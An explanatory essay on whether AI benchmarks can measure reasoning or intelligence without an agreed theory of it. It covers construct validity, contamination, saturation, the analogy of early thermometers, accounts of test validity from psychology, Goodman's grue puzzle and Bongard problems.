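# Whether AI benchmarks measure anything without a theory of intelligence, and why they saturate so soon

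## What a benchmark is and what it claims to measure

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be school mathematics problems, bugs to fix in real software, or puzzles made of coloured grids. Companies publish scores when they release a model, and journalists and investors read those scores as a measure of progress. Regulators use benchmarks too. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk.

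Many benchmark makers present their tests as measures of reasoning, or of intelligence itself. Critics answer that there is no agreed theory of intelligence, so a test of it can only be an educated guess about what intelligence requires. They also point out that AI systems often beat a new benchmark soon after its release. To judge this criticism, we need to know what goes into a score and what people conclude from it. Much of the vocabulary comes from psychology and educational testing, where the same problem arose with human test-takers long before language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) existed.

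### The parts of a benchmark

Each task or question in a benchmark is an item. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the items are grade-school word problems, and the scoring rule gives a point when the system's final answer exactly matches the stored one. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, use GSM8K to show how items and a scoring rule stand in for multi-step mathematical reasoning. That reasoning is the construct, psychologists' term for the general ability or trait that a test's makers want to measure. Researchers can't observe a construct directly, so they have to infer it from the scores.

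Exact matching is the simplest scoring rule. A software repair usually counts as correct only if the project's failing tests now pass and its other tests still do. For a research report, a person or a second language model grades the text against written criteria. A language model can also answer the same question differently on different runs, so its score depends on how the rule counts repeated attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example of a system that succeeds in 75% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, it has a 42% chance of passing three in a row (0.75³) and a 98% chance of passing at least once in three (1 − 0.25³).

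The harness is the software around a model during a test. It feeds the model the task and controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use. The harness is simple for multiple-choice questions, but it can affect the score considerably for an agent, a model that works through many steps such as opening files and running programs. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports two other models whose accuracy barely moved between three harnesses, though the cost per solved task roughly doubled for one of them. Because a score reflects both the model and the harness, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, labels the harness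 for each result on its newest benchmark and reports results from different harnesses separately.

A score of 60% means little unless you know how people do on the same items. The human baseline is the score or effort of tested people, used as a reference point. It depends on who took the test (experts, students, passers-by) and what they were given, so ARC Prize tries to give people and machines the same procedure and information.

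Most of a benchmark's remaining rules and procedures exist to keep the answers from the model being tested. Benchmark makers often publish some items, so that developers can learn the format, and hold others back. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, lists two held-back sets of 120 tasks each for its benchmark ARC-AGI-2. One is fully private and decides the final scores in a competition. The foundation calls the other "semi-private" because testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to the company's servers, and some may leak over time even if the company agrees to keep no data.

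They are guarding against contamination, which is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Language models learn from enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web, so a published benchmark can be included by accident. Bean and colleagues consider this likely even when developers act in good faith.

### Three claims that one score can support

If a system scores 95 out of 100 on a benchmark, the most modest conclusion is that it solved 95 of those items in that test harness and under that scoring rule. This conclusion requires only that the results were recorded accurately.

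People usually also want to know whether the system would do as well on other items like these. That requires inferring from a sample to a population, as a pollster does from a thousand voters to an electorate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on the fixed items "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar items "generalized accuracy". Estimates of generalized accuracy have a margin of error that reflects the choice of items. If the makers drew n items at random and the system solved a share p of them, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.95 and n = 100, this is about 2.2 percentage points, so the generalized accuracy is probably between 91% and 99%.

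The makers of a benchmark also have to define what "like these" means, which is harder than applying the formula. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the proper method as defining a universe of items and then sampling from it systematically. If the makers skip this, the claim can be wrong in ways the error margin does not cover. Bean and colleagues give the example of exams that forbid calculators. Exam writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict performance on the same problems with larger numbers.

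The most ambitious conclusion is that the system has a general ability, such as reasoning or intelligence. Adding more items cannot establish this, because there is no agreed universe of reasoning items to sample from. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, this conclusion involves a construct, because the tester reads the score as a measure of a quality that is not "operationally defined", meaning one that nobody is willing to equate with any particular measuring procedure.

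Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If the claim is that a system answers such questions accurately, the benchmark measures this directly, so construct validity is, in their phrase, "trivially satisfied". The evaluator still has to check whether the questions cover the three sciences fairly and whether the result holds in other settings. A claim that the system has general reasoning abilities beyond current human specialisms depends entirely on an argument linking the questions to those abilities, because nobody has measured them.

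Prediction often doesn't require a construct. Suppose someone wants to predict from a system's results on olympiad problems how it will do on problems from a linear algebra textbook. They can give both tests to many systems and check whether the scores correlate. If they do, the olympiad score is a useful predictor, and nobody has to decide whether the common factor should be called "mathematical reasoning".

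That works as long as one can name the other task and test it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) observes that it is impossible to test a general-purpose model on every task to which someone might apply it. Cronbach and Meehl described the same problem for counsellors, who must predict how a person will behave in situations for which no one has computed a correlation. Knowing that a client is prone to anxiety helps a counsellor make such predictions. In the same way, knowing that a model can reason would be more useful than any list of test results, which is why people want to claim it. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities.

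### Two programs that score 95 in addition

These claims can differ greatly. Suppose a test has 100 items, each asking for the sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The makers drew the items at random from the 10,000 possible pairs, counting 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 separately.

Two programs take the test, and each scores 95. One adds each pair column by column, carrying where needed, but a fault in its output garbles one answer in twenty. The other copies its answers from a table of 9,500 of the 10,000 pairs and their sums. It does no arithmetic, and it prints nothing when a pair is missing from the table.

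It is true that each program solved 95 of these items, and, perhaps less obviously, the claim about similar items also holds for both. Each will solve about 95 of another hundred pairs from the same range, even if those pairs are kept secret, because the table covers 95% of the range. A shopkeeper who only adds numbers below 100 could use either program and would have no reason to prefer one.

If the construct is addition, the claim about ability is true of the first program, though it has a flaw, and false of the second. A test with longer numbers, such as 417 + 386, separates them. On a hundred such items, the adder will again score about 95 and the table will score 0. A bigger table could include these items, but covering all pairs of numbers of up to k digits takes 10²ᵏ rows, which is a million for three digits and 10⁴⁰ for twenty, far more than any computer could store. The adder uses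 the same short procedure for numbers of every length.

Repeating the failed items would help a little. The adder's errors are random, so it will probably get most of its five failures right the second time, while the table will miss the same five every time. This is weaker evidence, since an adder with a systematic bug would also repeat its mistakes. Still, Cronbach and Meehl thought that watching how test-takers work and what kinds of errors they make was one of the best informal ways to learn what a score depends on.

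Suppose the table were much smaller, because its programmer had found the test online and stored only 95 of its items. The program would still score 95, but now even the claim about similar items would be false, because on a fresh draw of a hundred pairs it would get about one right on average. This is a pure case of contamination. A private test set would expose it immediately, though it would not have caught the large table.

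Both tables are shortcuts, meaning ways of getting items right without using the ability the test is for. A shortcut need not involve leaked answers. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* retells the best-known case, that of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who tapped out answers to sums with his hoof and convinced many experts that he could think. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans was using small changes in the questioner's expression to tell when to stop tapping. More sums of the same kind, from questioners who knew the answers and whose faces he could see, would not have revealed this.

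Construct validity is the degree to which scores on a test reflect the construct that its makers want to measure. It depends on who takes the test as well as on the items. The hundred-item addition test has high construct validity for ten-year-olds, because no child memorises 9,500 sums, so a child who scores 95 can add. Its validity is low for computer programs, which can memorise that many. Mitchell, a computer scientist who works on analogy and abstraction, notes more generally that exams designed for people may rest on assumptions about human minds, such as limits on memory, that do not hold for AI systems.

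### When scores reach the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish the best systems, usually because they score near its ceiling. The addition test is nearly saturated. If a new program scores 98 on its own random draw of a hundred items, it leads the adder by 3 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.6 points, so the lead could easily be luck. Items that are too easy for the test-taker are of little use for measurement. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency* gives the example of asking a leading model for 1 + 1, and identifies the most informative items as those the model has roughly an even chance of getting right.

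Anthropic recommends keeping saturated benchmark tasks as a routine check, since a sudden drop from near 100% is a sign that a change has broken something. Claims about these items and similar ones are as sound at 99% as at 60%, but the benchmark can no longer rank models. A top score still doesn't settle whether a model has the ability, because an adder without the fault and a table without gaps would both score 100%.

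The addition example was easy to settle because arithmetic fixes the right answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs that nobody has ever written down. There was no doubt that 417 + 386 falls under the ability, or that a program which fails all such items lacks it. Few other abilities have rules like these, and abstract reasoning has no agreed equivalent. The testing profession does expect a theory to guide intelligence tests. NCME's *Assessment Glossary*, from the US body for educational measurement, defines an intelligence test as one that follows "some recognized theory of intelligence". Criticism of AI benchmarks centers on whether a claim about a general ability is ever well-defined without such a theory, and on what we can infer about that claim from rapid saturation. A system that reaches the top of a reasoning test soon after the test is released may have learned to reason,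 or it may be doing something closer to looking up answers in a very large table. The test's makers may also have misjudged what their items require.

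## The argument that benchmarks without a theory are educated guesses

Test makers have misjudged their items before. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Hackett's essay *The biggest mistake in AI research* quotes this as an early case of a benchmark going wrong. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves, but it could do nothing except play chess. Newell, Shaw and Simon knew as much about intelligence as anyone alive, but their guess about what requires it was wrong.

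Critics of today's benchmarks think that their designers are still guessing. The argument has four steps:

1. A score measures an ability only if someone can explain how the ability produces right answers on the test, and why other methods would not.
2. Nobody has an agreed explanation of this kind for intelligence.
3. Designers therefore choose items by intuition, picking tasks that seem to them to need intelligence.
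4. The score is a definite number, but nobody can say what definite thing it measures.

Researchers do not agree on what intelligence is. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, cites a list of 70 definitions that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, and adds that the field has many definitions of general intelligence but no plausible theory. A theory would not only define what counts as intelligent but also explain what goes on inside an intelligent system and predict what it will do next. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still seeks a definition that means the same thing when we compare two people, two machines, or a person and a machine.

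A model's score on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, is, for example, a definite number with an unclear meaning. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a simple average across questions counts law almost six times as heavily. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, point out that there is no reason to think law is the better indicator of general intelligence. MMLU's makers said only that it measured knowledge that models pick up in training, but the makers of a later version described benchmarks like it as measures of general intelligence.

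### Versions of the charge

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) mainly criticise how designers choose tasks. Their examples are ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks that its makers presented as a test of general language understanding. If such benchmarks tracked general abilities, Raji and colleagues would expect the designers to have chosen tasks systematically, or from specific theories of those abilities. Instead, the tasks looked to them like "samples of convenience", which each team had assembled from whatever was easily available. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, and finds a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

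Modern benchmarking began as a remedy for too much theory. In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted shared datasets and a neutral scorer, in response to a complaint that the glamour of would-be theories was deceiving the field. This worked well because transcribing speech was itself the goal, so it didn't have to be a sign of anything deeper. Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks of that sort but object to using the same method for "language understanding" or "visual understanding" in general, which they think no finite dataset can represent.

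The criticism of convenience sampling applies less to ARC, which François Chollet published in 2019 together with an explicit definition of intelligence and a list of the basic concepts that the puzzles draw on. He still had to use his judgement to invent the individual puzzles, and many researchers prefer other definitions of intelligence.

Roitblat's objection still applies to ARC, because it concerns what anyone can infer from success. People reason that a generally intelligent system would pass the test, that this system passed, and that it is therefore generally intelligent. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. In Roitblat's example, knowing that cookies are missing from the jar doesn't tell you who took them. He also discusses a well-known type of test item that asks what a pronoun refers to: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence."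 A program might identify "they" without the common sense the designers thought necessary, if "feared" occurs more often near "councilmen" than near "demonstrators" in ordinary text.

For ARC, Roitblat imagines a company generating every grid that fits the puzzles' constraints and paying people to label each one with the transformation it shows. The model would then only reproduce the labellers' decisions. Generating every grid is impossible, since even a 3-by-3 grid in ten colours has a billion possible colourings, and ARC grids can be as large as 30 by 30. But developers can realistically invent puzzles in bulk and train models on those. Hackett describes the winners of ARC's 2025 contest as doing roughly this.

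The appeal to logic would also rule out medical diagnosis, in which doctors infer diseases from symptoms. Doctors can do this because they know which other causes are likely and can look for evidence that would tell them apart. Roitblat seems to accept this, since he calls for carefully designed experiments to test whether a competence is general. His argument is then that a score alone does not exclude rival explanations, so somebody has to name and test them. Yet when AI systems succeed on Bongard problems or similar visual puzzles, researchers rarely check in depth whether the systems have grasped the concepts involved, according to Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*.

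*On the theory-laden nature of benchmarks*, a short 2025 essay by the blogger awxlong, argues that all benchmarks, ARC included, consist of problems that people anticipated, so the designers' ideas about intelligence are already built in. This is compatible with the critics' complaint, because a benchmark can contain its designers' assumptions and still lack a theory in the critics' sense if the designers have never written those assumptions down where others could check them. The essay proposes a benchmark that grows by itself, with one AI agent composing harder problems out of simpler ones while another solves them. The loop would still start from problems that a person designed, and combinations of those problems might never go beyond what that person had in mind.

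Sühr and colleagues grant that human intelligence tests do rest on theory. Their objection is that both the theory and the calibration concern people. If you strap a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, it may show a number, but you would not conclude from a reading of 0 that the robot is dead. They state the requirement formally. In the usual model, a person's score on item *i* is

X_i = α_i + λ_i·ξ + ε_i

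where ξ is the hidden trait, α_i is a constant for the item, ε_i is noise, and λ_i, the "loading", is how strongly the trait shows up in that item. A test has measurement invariance across groups if people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. In symbols, F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y) for every group g.

A vocabulary question shows how this can fail. Among children who grow up with the same language, those who know more words tend to do better at other mental tasks, so the loading is positive. Every large language model has been trained on text containing nearly all the words in the dictionary, so the same question may reveal nothing about differences between models. Researchers can check for this by comparing loadings estimated separately for people and models. If the loadings differ, either the test is flawed or the trait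 works differently in the two groups. This is a strong objection to giving a chatbot an IQ test, but it doesn't apply to benchmarks calibrated on AI systems from the start, which are what Sühr and colleagues want people to build.

### How many benchmarks define what they measure

These critics all argue from chosen examples. Bean and colleagues tried to find out how common the problem is, starting with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, nearly all published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model cut them to 522. Twenty-nine experts read those, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so small differences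 in the percentages mean little.

Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. So about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition, 37% had a contested one and 22% had none. 12.3% took their items solely from readily available datasets, which Raji and colleagues call a sample of convenience. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0% used statistical tests or margins of error when comparing models.

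Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the phenomenon they want to measure, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, sample items that represent the whole task, and disclose the drawbacks of reusing old data. They should also prepare for contamination, use proper statistics, study the errors that models make, and justify the claim that the score reflects the phenomenon. Where people disagree about a definition, Bean and colleagues suggest at least stating what the phenomenon is not. For example, a designer who cannot define reasoning can still say that it does not include repeating a memorised answer, and write items that separate the two.

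The review covers academic papers, so it may miss benchmarks that AI companies publish. Its figures support the critics' claim that designers often work without an agreed definition of what they are measuring. But it also shows that a large minority of benchmarks don't need a theory of intelligence, because they measure something with an accepted definition. For example, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They want more clarity only where people treat the result as a measure of "logical reasoning".

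### Thermometers came before a theory of heat

People can build a measuring instrument before they have a theory of what it measures. Instrument makers were producing thermometers in the 1600s, about two centuries before physicists had a satisfactory theory of heat. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes the circular problem that early investigators faced. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, they had to compare its volume with its temperature, which required a thermometer they already trusted.

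They got out of it gradually. They looked for fixed points, such as melting ice and boiling water, and when boiling water proved less constant than they had hoped, they measured the steam above it instead. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type, on the principle that if the type was good, they should at least agree. Mercury thermometers disagreed at high temperatures if the makers had used different kinds of glass, while air thermometers agreed much better. Then William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the new theory of thermodynamics to define temperature without reference to any particular substance, which let physicists correct even the air thermometer. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration, in which people start from a standard they know to be imperfect and use it to build a better one.

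*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites Chang for the idea that scientists "invented" temperature as a construct, and argues that nothing in principle prevents doing the same for cognitive abilities. The history of temperature certainly shows that people can start measuring without a finished theory. It is also a reason to keep making imperfect benchmarks, since nobody could have improved the thermometer without having one.

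The analogy is weaker as a defence of the scores we have now. AI has no equivalent of melting ice, because there is no system that anyone can reproduce and that everyone agrees has a certain amount of intelligence. Benchmarks also have a problem that thermometers don't, because companies train models to do well on them, which can break the connection between the score and the ability. Hackett explains this danger with Goodhart's law, the observation that an indirect measure stops being useful once people aim at it. He thinks human IQ tests can work as indirect measures partly because nobody designs people to pass them.

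Benchmarks also have to go through this iteration. *Do we, can we, have a science of intelligence?*, an essay on the need for a theory, compares today's AI with medicine before germ theory, when doctors blamed bad air and bled their patients. Doctors had plenty of observations, but a wrong theory made them misread them. Regnault could tell from the disagreements between his thermometers which type to drop. In AI, by contrast, *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) describes a cycle in which optimists treat each saturated benchmark as progress towards general intelligence, sceptics dismiss it, and "little is learned". That is too harsh when a new benchmark corrects a known fault in the last one, as sometimes happens. Still, the comparison with thermometers only supports benchmark makers who can say what they learned from a failed benchmark.

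### Intelligence as whatever the tests test

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in the *New Republic* that "intelligence is what the tests test". He meant this as a narrow starting point until research could extend it. Taken as a complete definition, it is a form of operationalism, the view that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. On this view an ARC score needs no further justification, because the score is all that "intelligence" refers to.

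This removes the gap between score and ability, but if each test defines its own quantity, two tests can't agree or disagree about how intelligent a system is. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, note that a consistent operationalist would have to say that data alone never show two instruments to be measuring the same property. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 would then measure unrelated quantities despite their shared name. No one could call a score misleading either. Even a program that had memorised the answer key would be intelligent by definition, so keeping test items secret would be pointless.

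Few benchmark makers accept those consequences. They hide their items, worry about contamination and replace benchmarks they consider too easy to game, which makes sense only if they care about something other than the score. Boring's formula may reasonably describe how people begin to measure something, but it doesn't help them choose between two tests, which is where the critics say a theory is missing.

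### Generality in place of intelligence

Perhaps nobody needs to measure intelligence. Dhar and colleagues separate three assumptions behind intelligence benchmarks: that we want systems that do well on a wide range of tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters (stability), and that a real inner property, intelligence, produces the performance (realism). They argue for keeping only generality.

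Their definition starts from a function f_M(t), model M's performance on task t, on a scale from 0 to 1. If Q is a probability distribution over tasks, M's generality is its expected performance,

E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

which is an average that weights each task by how likely it is to come up. A realist would write E_{t∼Q}[g_t(I(M))] instead, where I(M) is a set of numbers that describes the model's intelligence and g_t converts it into a score on task t. Dhar and colleagues think that I(M) adds nothing to what one can observe.

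They also see that an average can hide a lot. One model may fail only the hardest tasks and another only trivial ones, and the two can have the same mean. So they add a curve, ψ_M(h), for the model's average success on tasks of difficulty h, and calculate how widely its successes are spread along the difficulty scale:

S_M² = ∫ (h − h̄_M)² ψ_M(h) dh

where h̄_M is the average difficulty, weighted by success. Their measure of generality is then Γ_M = 1/S_M. A high value is supposed to belong to a model that succeeds reliably up to some level of difficulty and then declines cleanly.

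The formula is useful only for comparing models with about the same overall ability, so it can't replace a measure of ability. Suppose a model solves every task up to difficulty H and nothing harder. The integral is then H³/12, which makes Γ about 3.5 when H = 1 and about 0.43 when H = 4. The model with H = 4 can do everything the other can, and much more, but its generality score is only one-eighth as high.

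Dhar and colleagues argue against intelligence benchmarks by comparing models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with their standing on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. A model with a higher ARC score does not necessarily do better on LMArena. They find a similar mismatch with several practical tasks, including answering questions and extracting names and other entities from text. This is a reason not to choose a chatbot by its ARC score. But it doesn't show that ARC measures nothing, because voters may reward tone and formatting, which a test of abstract reasoning need not track. When two measures disagree, we need some idea of what each is for before we can decide which is at fault.

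The more serious difficulty is choosing Q. Dhar and colleagues ask evaluators to specify "a diverse and representative sample of tasks", but somebody has to decide what the sample should represent and how much weight to give chess, tax returns and comforting the bereaved, which is the same problem as choosing items. Their main theoretical result, that testing on *n* tasks tightens the guarantee about future performance by a factor of about √n, also assumes that the future tasks come from the same Q. This is fine for a company that knows its own workload, since it could measure performance on a sample of last year's work. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* recommends much the same, with benchmarks closer to particular jobs and weaker claims about models. Generality can replace intelligence wherever people can say in advance which tasks they care about, but not for unforeseen tasks, which are why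 people want to speak of abilities in the first place.

### Tests that can only rule an ability out

Some benchmark makers claim less for their tests than critics assume. Lukas Donkers, a game developer who worked on ARC-AGI-3, says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that saturating the benchmark would not mean artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. But as long as it remains unsolved, he says, "you can be very confident that we don't have AGI". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum makes the same distinction about ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, in a discussion of *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

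Reasoning from a failed test avoids Roitblat's fallacy. If a general intelligence would pass a test and a system fails it, it follows that the system is not a general intelligence. The lookup table's failure on three-digit sums was conclusive in the same way.

But someone still has to defend the premise that a general intelligence would pass. Arithmetic guarantees that premise for a test of addition. For ARC, the evidence is that people can do the puzzles. ARC Prize gave ARC-AGI-2 to 400 people, and the average person scored 66%, according to an interview in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*. Most of us would call those people generally intelligent, yet on average they missed about a third of the test. So the premise has to be about some score below 100%, or about what people can do as a group, and neither follows from the definition of general intelligence.

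Systems also fail benchmarks for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a specific format, which can itself be difficult for a model. Similarly, a person may fail a visual reasoning test because of poor eyesight. An otherwise very capable system might also fail because it lacks a single skill. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* criticises sceptics for treating a low score as evidence that language models can never acquire the ability.

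With these cautions, the negative use of a benchmark is the easiest to justify. A large gap between people and machines on tasks that people find easy shows that the machines, as tested, lack something that people have. Once systems reach the human level, the benchmark can no longer show this, and someone who draws only negative conclusions from it can conclude nothing more about those systems.

### Two accounts of what makes a test valid

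How much theory a test needs depends on what one thinks validity is. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares the main accounts of validity from psychology and applies them to language models. Two of these accounts lead to very different replies to the critics.

Cronbach and Meehl argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a network of predictions, which they called a nomological network. Anyone who says that a test measures reasoning commits to a set of expected results. Freiesleben takes his example from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used map of human mental abilities. Scores on a reasoning test should rise with scores on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and should be more or less unrelated to emotional intelligence. Two independent tests of the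 same narrow skill, such as continuing a number sequence, should agree closely. Results that match the predictions support the test. If the results don't match, researchers have to change either the test or the network.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues rejected this in 2004. They argued that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand. For Borsboom, correlations are not enough, "no matter what their size", because two things can rise and fall together without either measuring the other.

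The critics' opening premise, that someone must explain how the ability produces right answers, is close to Borsboom's requirement. We could satisfy it for the two addition programs by reading the code, but language models are much harder to read. Freiesleben notes that researchers have found the mechanisms models use for narrow tasks such as addition, but that results for broad abilities such as reasoning remain fragmentary. One can still adopt the causal view as a working hypothesis. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, assumes that AI systems have stable hidden attributes and tries to construct measures of them. But researchers then have to establish that the attribute exists and can't take it for granted when they use a benchmark.

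Freiesleben prefers the network for language models. Test makers can use it without settling whether a model really possesses reasoning. They draw up the network, build tests for the narrow skills, combine the results into a score for the broad ability, and check the correlations. He also points out that the approach is more practical here than in psychology, because it is easy to run dozens of benchmarks on the same model but hard to get the same people to sit dozens of tests.

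A failed prediction is hard to interpret. Freiesleben cites studies in which language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, a combination that a theory of human abilities would not predict. The reasoning benchmark could be faulty, or reasoning and memory could be related differently in machines. The data alone don't show which explanation is right. Freiesleben recommends suspecting the benchmark first, because AI researchers have less experience in building tests than psychologists do.

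Developers can also train a model on material resembling every test in the network, a risk he does not discuss at length. The model's scores might then show the expected pattern because people's scores show it, or because all the scores rise with the amount of training. Borsboom's objection to relying on correlations is therefore more pressing for machines than for people, and is a good reason to look inside the models where possible. But even a partial network is better than a score alone, because it contains predictions that can turn out to be false.

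### The version of the argument that survives

The premise that measurement needs an agreed theory of intelligence is too strong. Scientists learned to measure temperature without an agreed theory of heat, and on Cronbach and Meehl's account, a tester can start with a few predictions and improve them. Many benchmarks are not presented as tests of intelligence. The conclusion that a score measures nothing definite is also too strong, since a score at least measures performance on the benchmark's items, and often on similar ones.

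A more modest argument still holds, and a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman helps to state it. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman defined a new word, "grue", for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. All the emeralds examined so far are therefore grue as well as green. These observations fit both descriptions equally, but the first emerald dug up after that date will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

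*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies this to benchmarks. Suppose a model does well on a set of legal questions that come with the relevant texts. Its success fits "general legal reasoning", "answering legal questions when someone supplies the text" and "recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources". All three descriptions fit every item in the test, but they lead to different predictions about how the model would handle a lawyer's request for a memo that requires finding current law and comparing sources. A thousand more questions of the original kind might not separate them, just as observing more green emeralds before the date would not.

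To tell which description is right, a tester needs a task on which the descriptions predict different results. Finding one requires the tester to say what the ability should involve and what it should let a system do on other tasks. This account may be incomplete or wrong, so it also needs testing, however sensible it sounds. Reynolds mentions companies that advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) because of how they had built them. Researchers tested the tools and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

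The criticism therefore still applies to benchmarks whose makers make a broad claim without stating a testable account to support it. For those benchmarks, it is fair to call the inference from score to ability an "educated guess", however carefully the makers wrote and scored the items. A designer can answer the criticism without a complete theory of intelligence by naming the most likely rival explanations of a high score and including items that a model would fail if those explanations were correct.

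## Bongard problems: how a set of puzzles stands in for an ability

A Bongard problem is a visual puzzle made of twelve small black-and-white drawings, six on the left and six on the right. The solver has to state the rule that separates the two sides. Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet computer scientist, published the first hundred in an appendix to his 1967 book on pattern recognition, as a challenge for machine vision.

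Bongard wanted to show that the pattern recognisers of his day were inadequate. They treated each picture as a point in a many-dimensional space and looked for a flat boundary between two classes. Linhares (2000), in *A glimpse at the metaphysics of Bongard problems*, compares the classes to the water and the sponge in a wet sponge, which are so mixed together that no flat boundary can separate them.

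The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the puzzles famous in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He placed the ability to solve them near "the core of 'pure' intelligence", though he left open whether pure intelligence exists. For Hofstadter, perceiving something often means seeing it as something else, which is a kind of analogy. Problem 96, for example, contains only groups of lines, yet its answer is "triangles versus quadrangles". In problem 97 the solver has to see a ring of small triangles as a circle. Hofstadter sketched a program for solving such puzzles, modelled on an early speech-recognition system, but never built it.

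### One puzzle, several rules

In problem 6, each drawing on the left shows a triangle and each drawing on the right shows a four-sided figure. Bongard's answer is "triangles" and "quadrangles". But the rule could also be that the figures on the right have more corners, or that each drawing on the left contains exactly one figure, a triangle. All these rules fit the twelve drawings but classify new ones differently, as in Goodman's puzzle about green and grue emeralds. A pentagon would belong on the right if the rule is "more corners", and on neither side if it is "quadrangles". A drawing of two triangles would belong on the left under Bongard's rule but not under "exactly one".

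Other rival rules are much less natural. In problem 71, the drawings on the left contain a figure inside a figure inside another, and those on the right do not. Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel (2018), in *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning*, gave a standard classifier simple measurements of the figures, such as area and perimeter. The classifier separated the two sides using small, accidental differences in perimeter that have nothing to do with nesting.

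Accidents like this are easy to find with only twelve drawings. Suppose a yes-or-no feature is unrelated to the puzzle and equally likely to be yes or no for each drawing. The probability that it separates the left drawings from the right ones, with either side as the "yes" side, is 2/2¹², or 1 in 2,048. A program that tries a few thousand such features will probably find one that works by luck. So a right answer has to do more than separate the two sides, and something other than the drawings must determine which of the fitting rules is correct.

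### What counts as an object

Linhares argued that the difficulty begins before the solver compares any rules, because the solver first has to decide what the objects in a drawing are. The solver has to treat a triangle as one object in problem 6 but as three line segments in problems 85 and 91. A line crossed by another counts as one line in problem 85 but as two in problem 87.

The solver can't answer these questions from one drawing alone and has to look at the others. Linhares expresses this by writing the description of an arrangement X as P(X, S) rather than P(X), where S is the scene to which X belongs. If he is right, no program can solve the whole collection by first describing each drawing separately and then passing the descriptions to a reasoning module.

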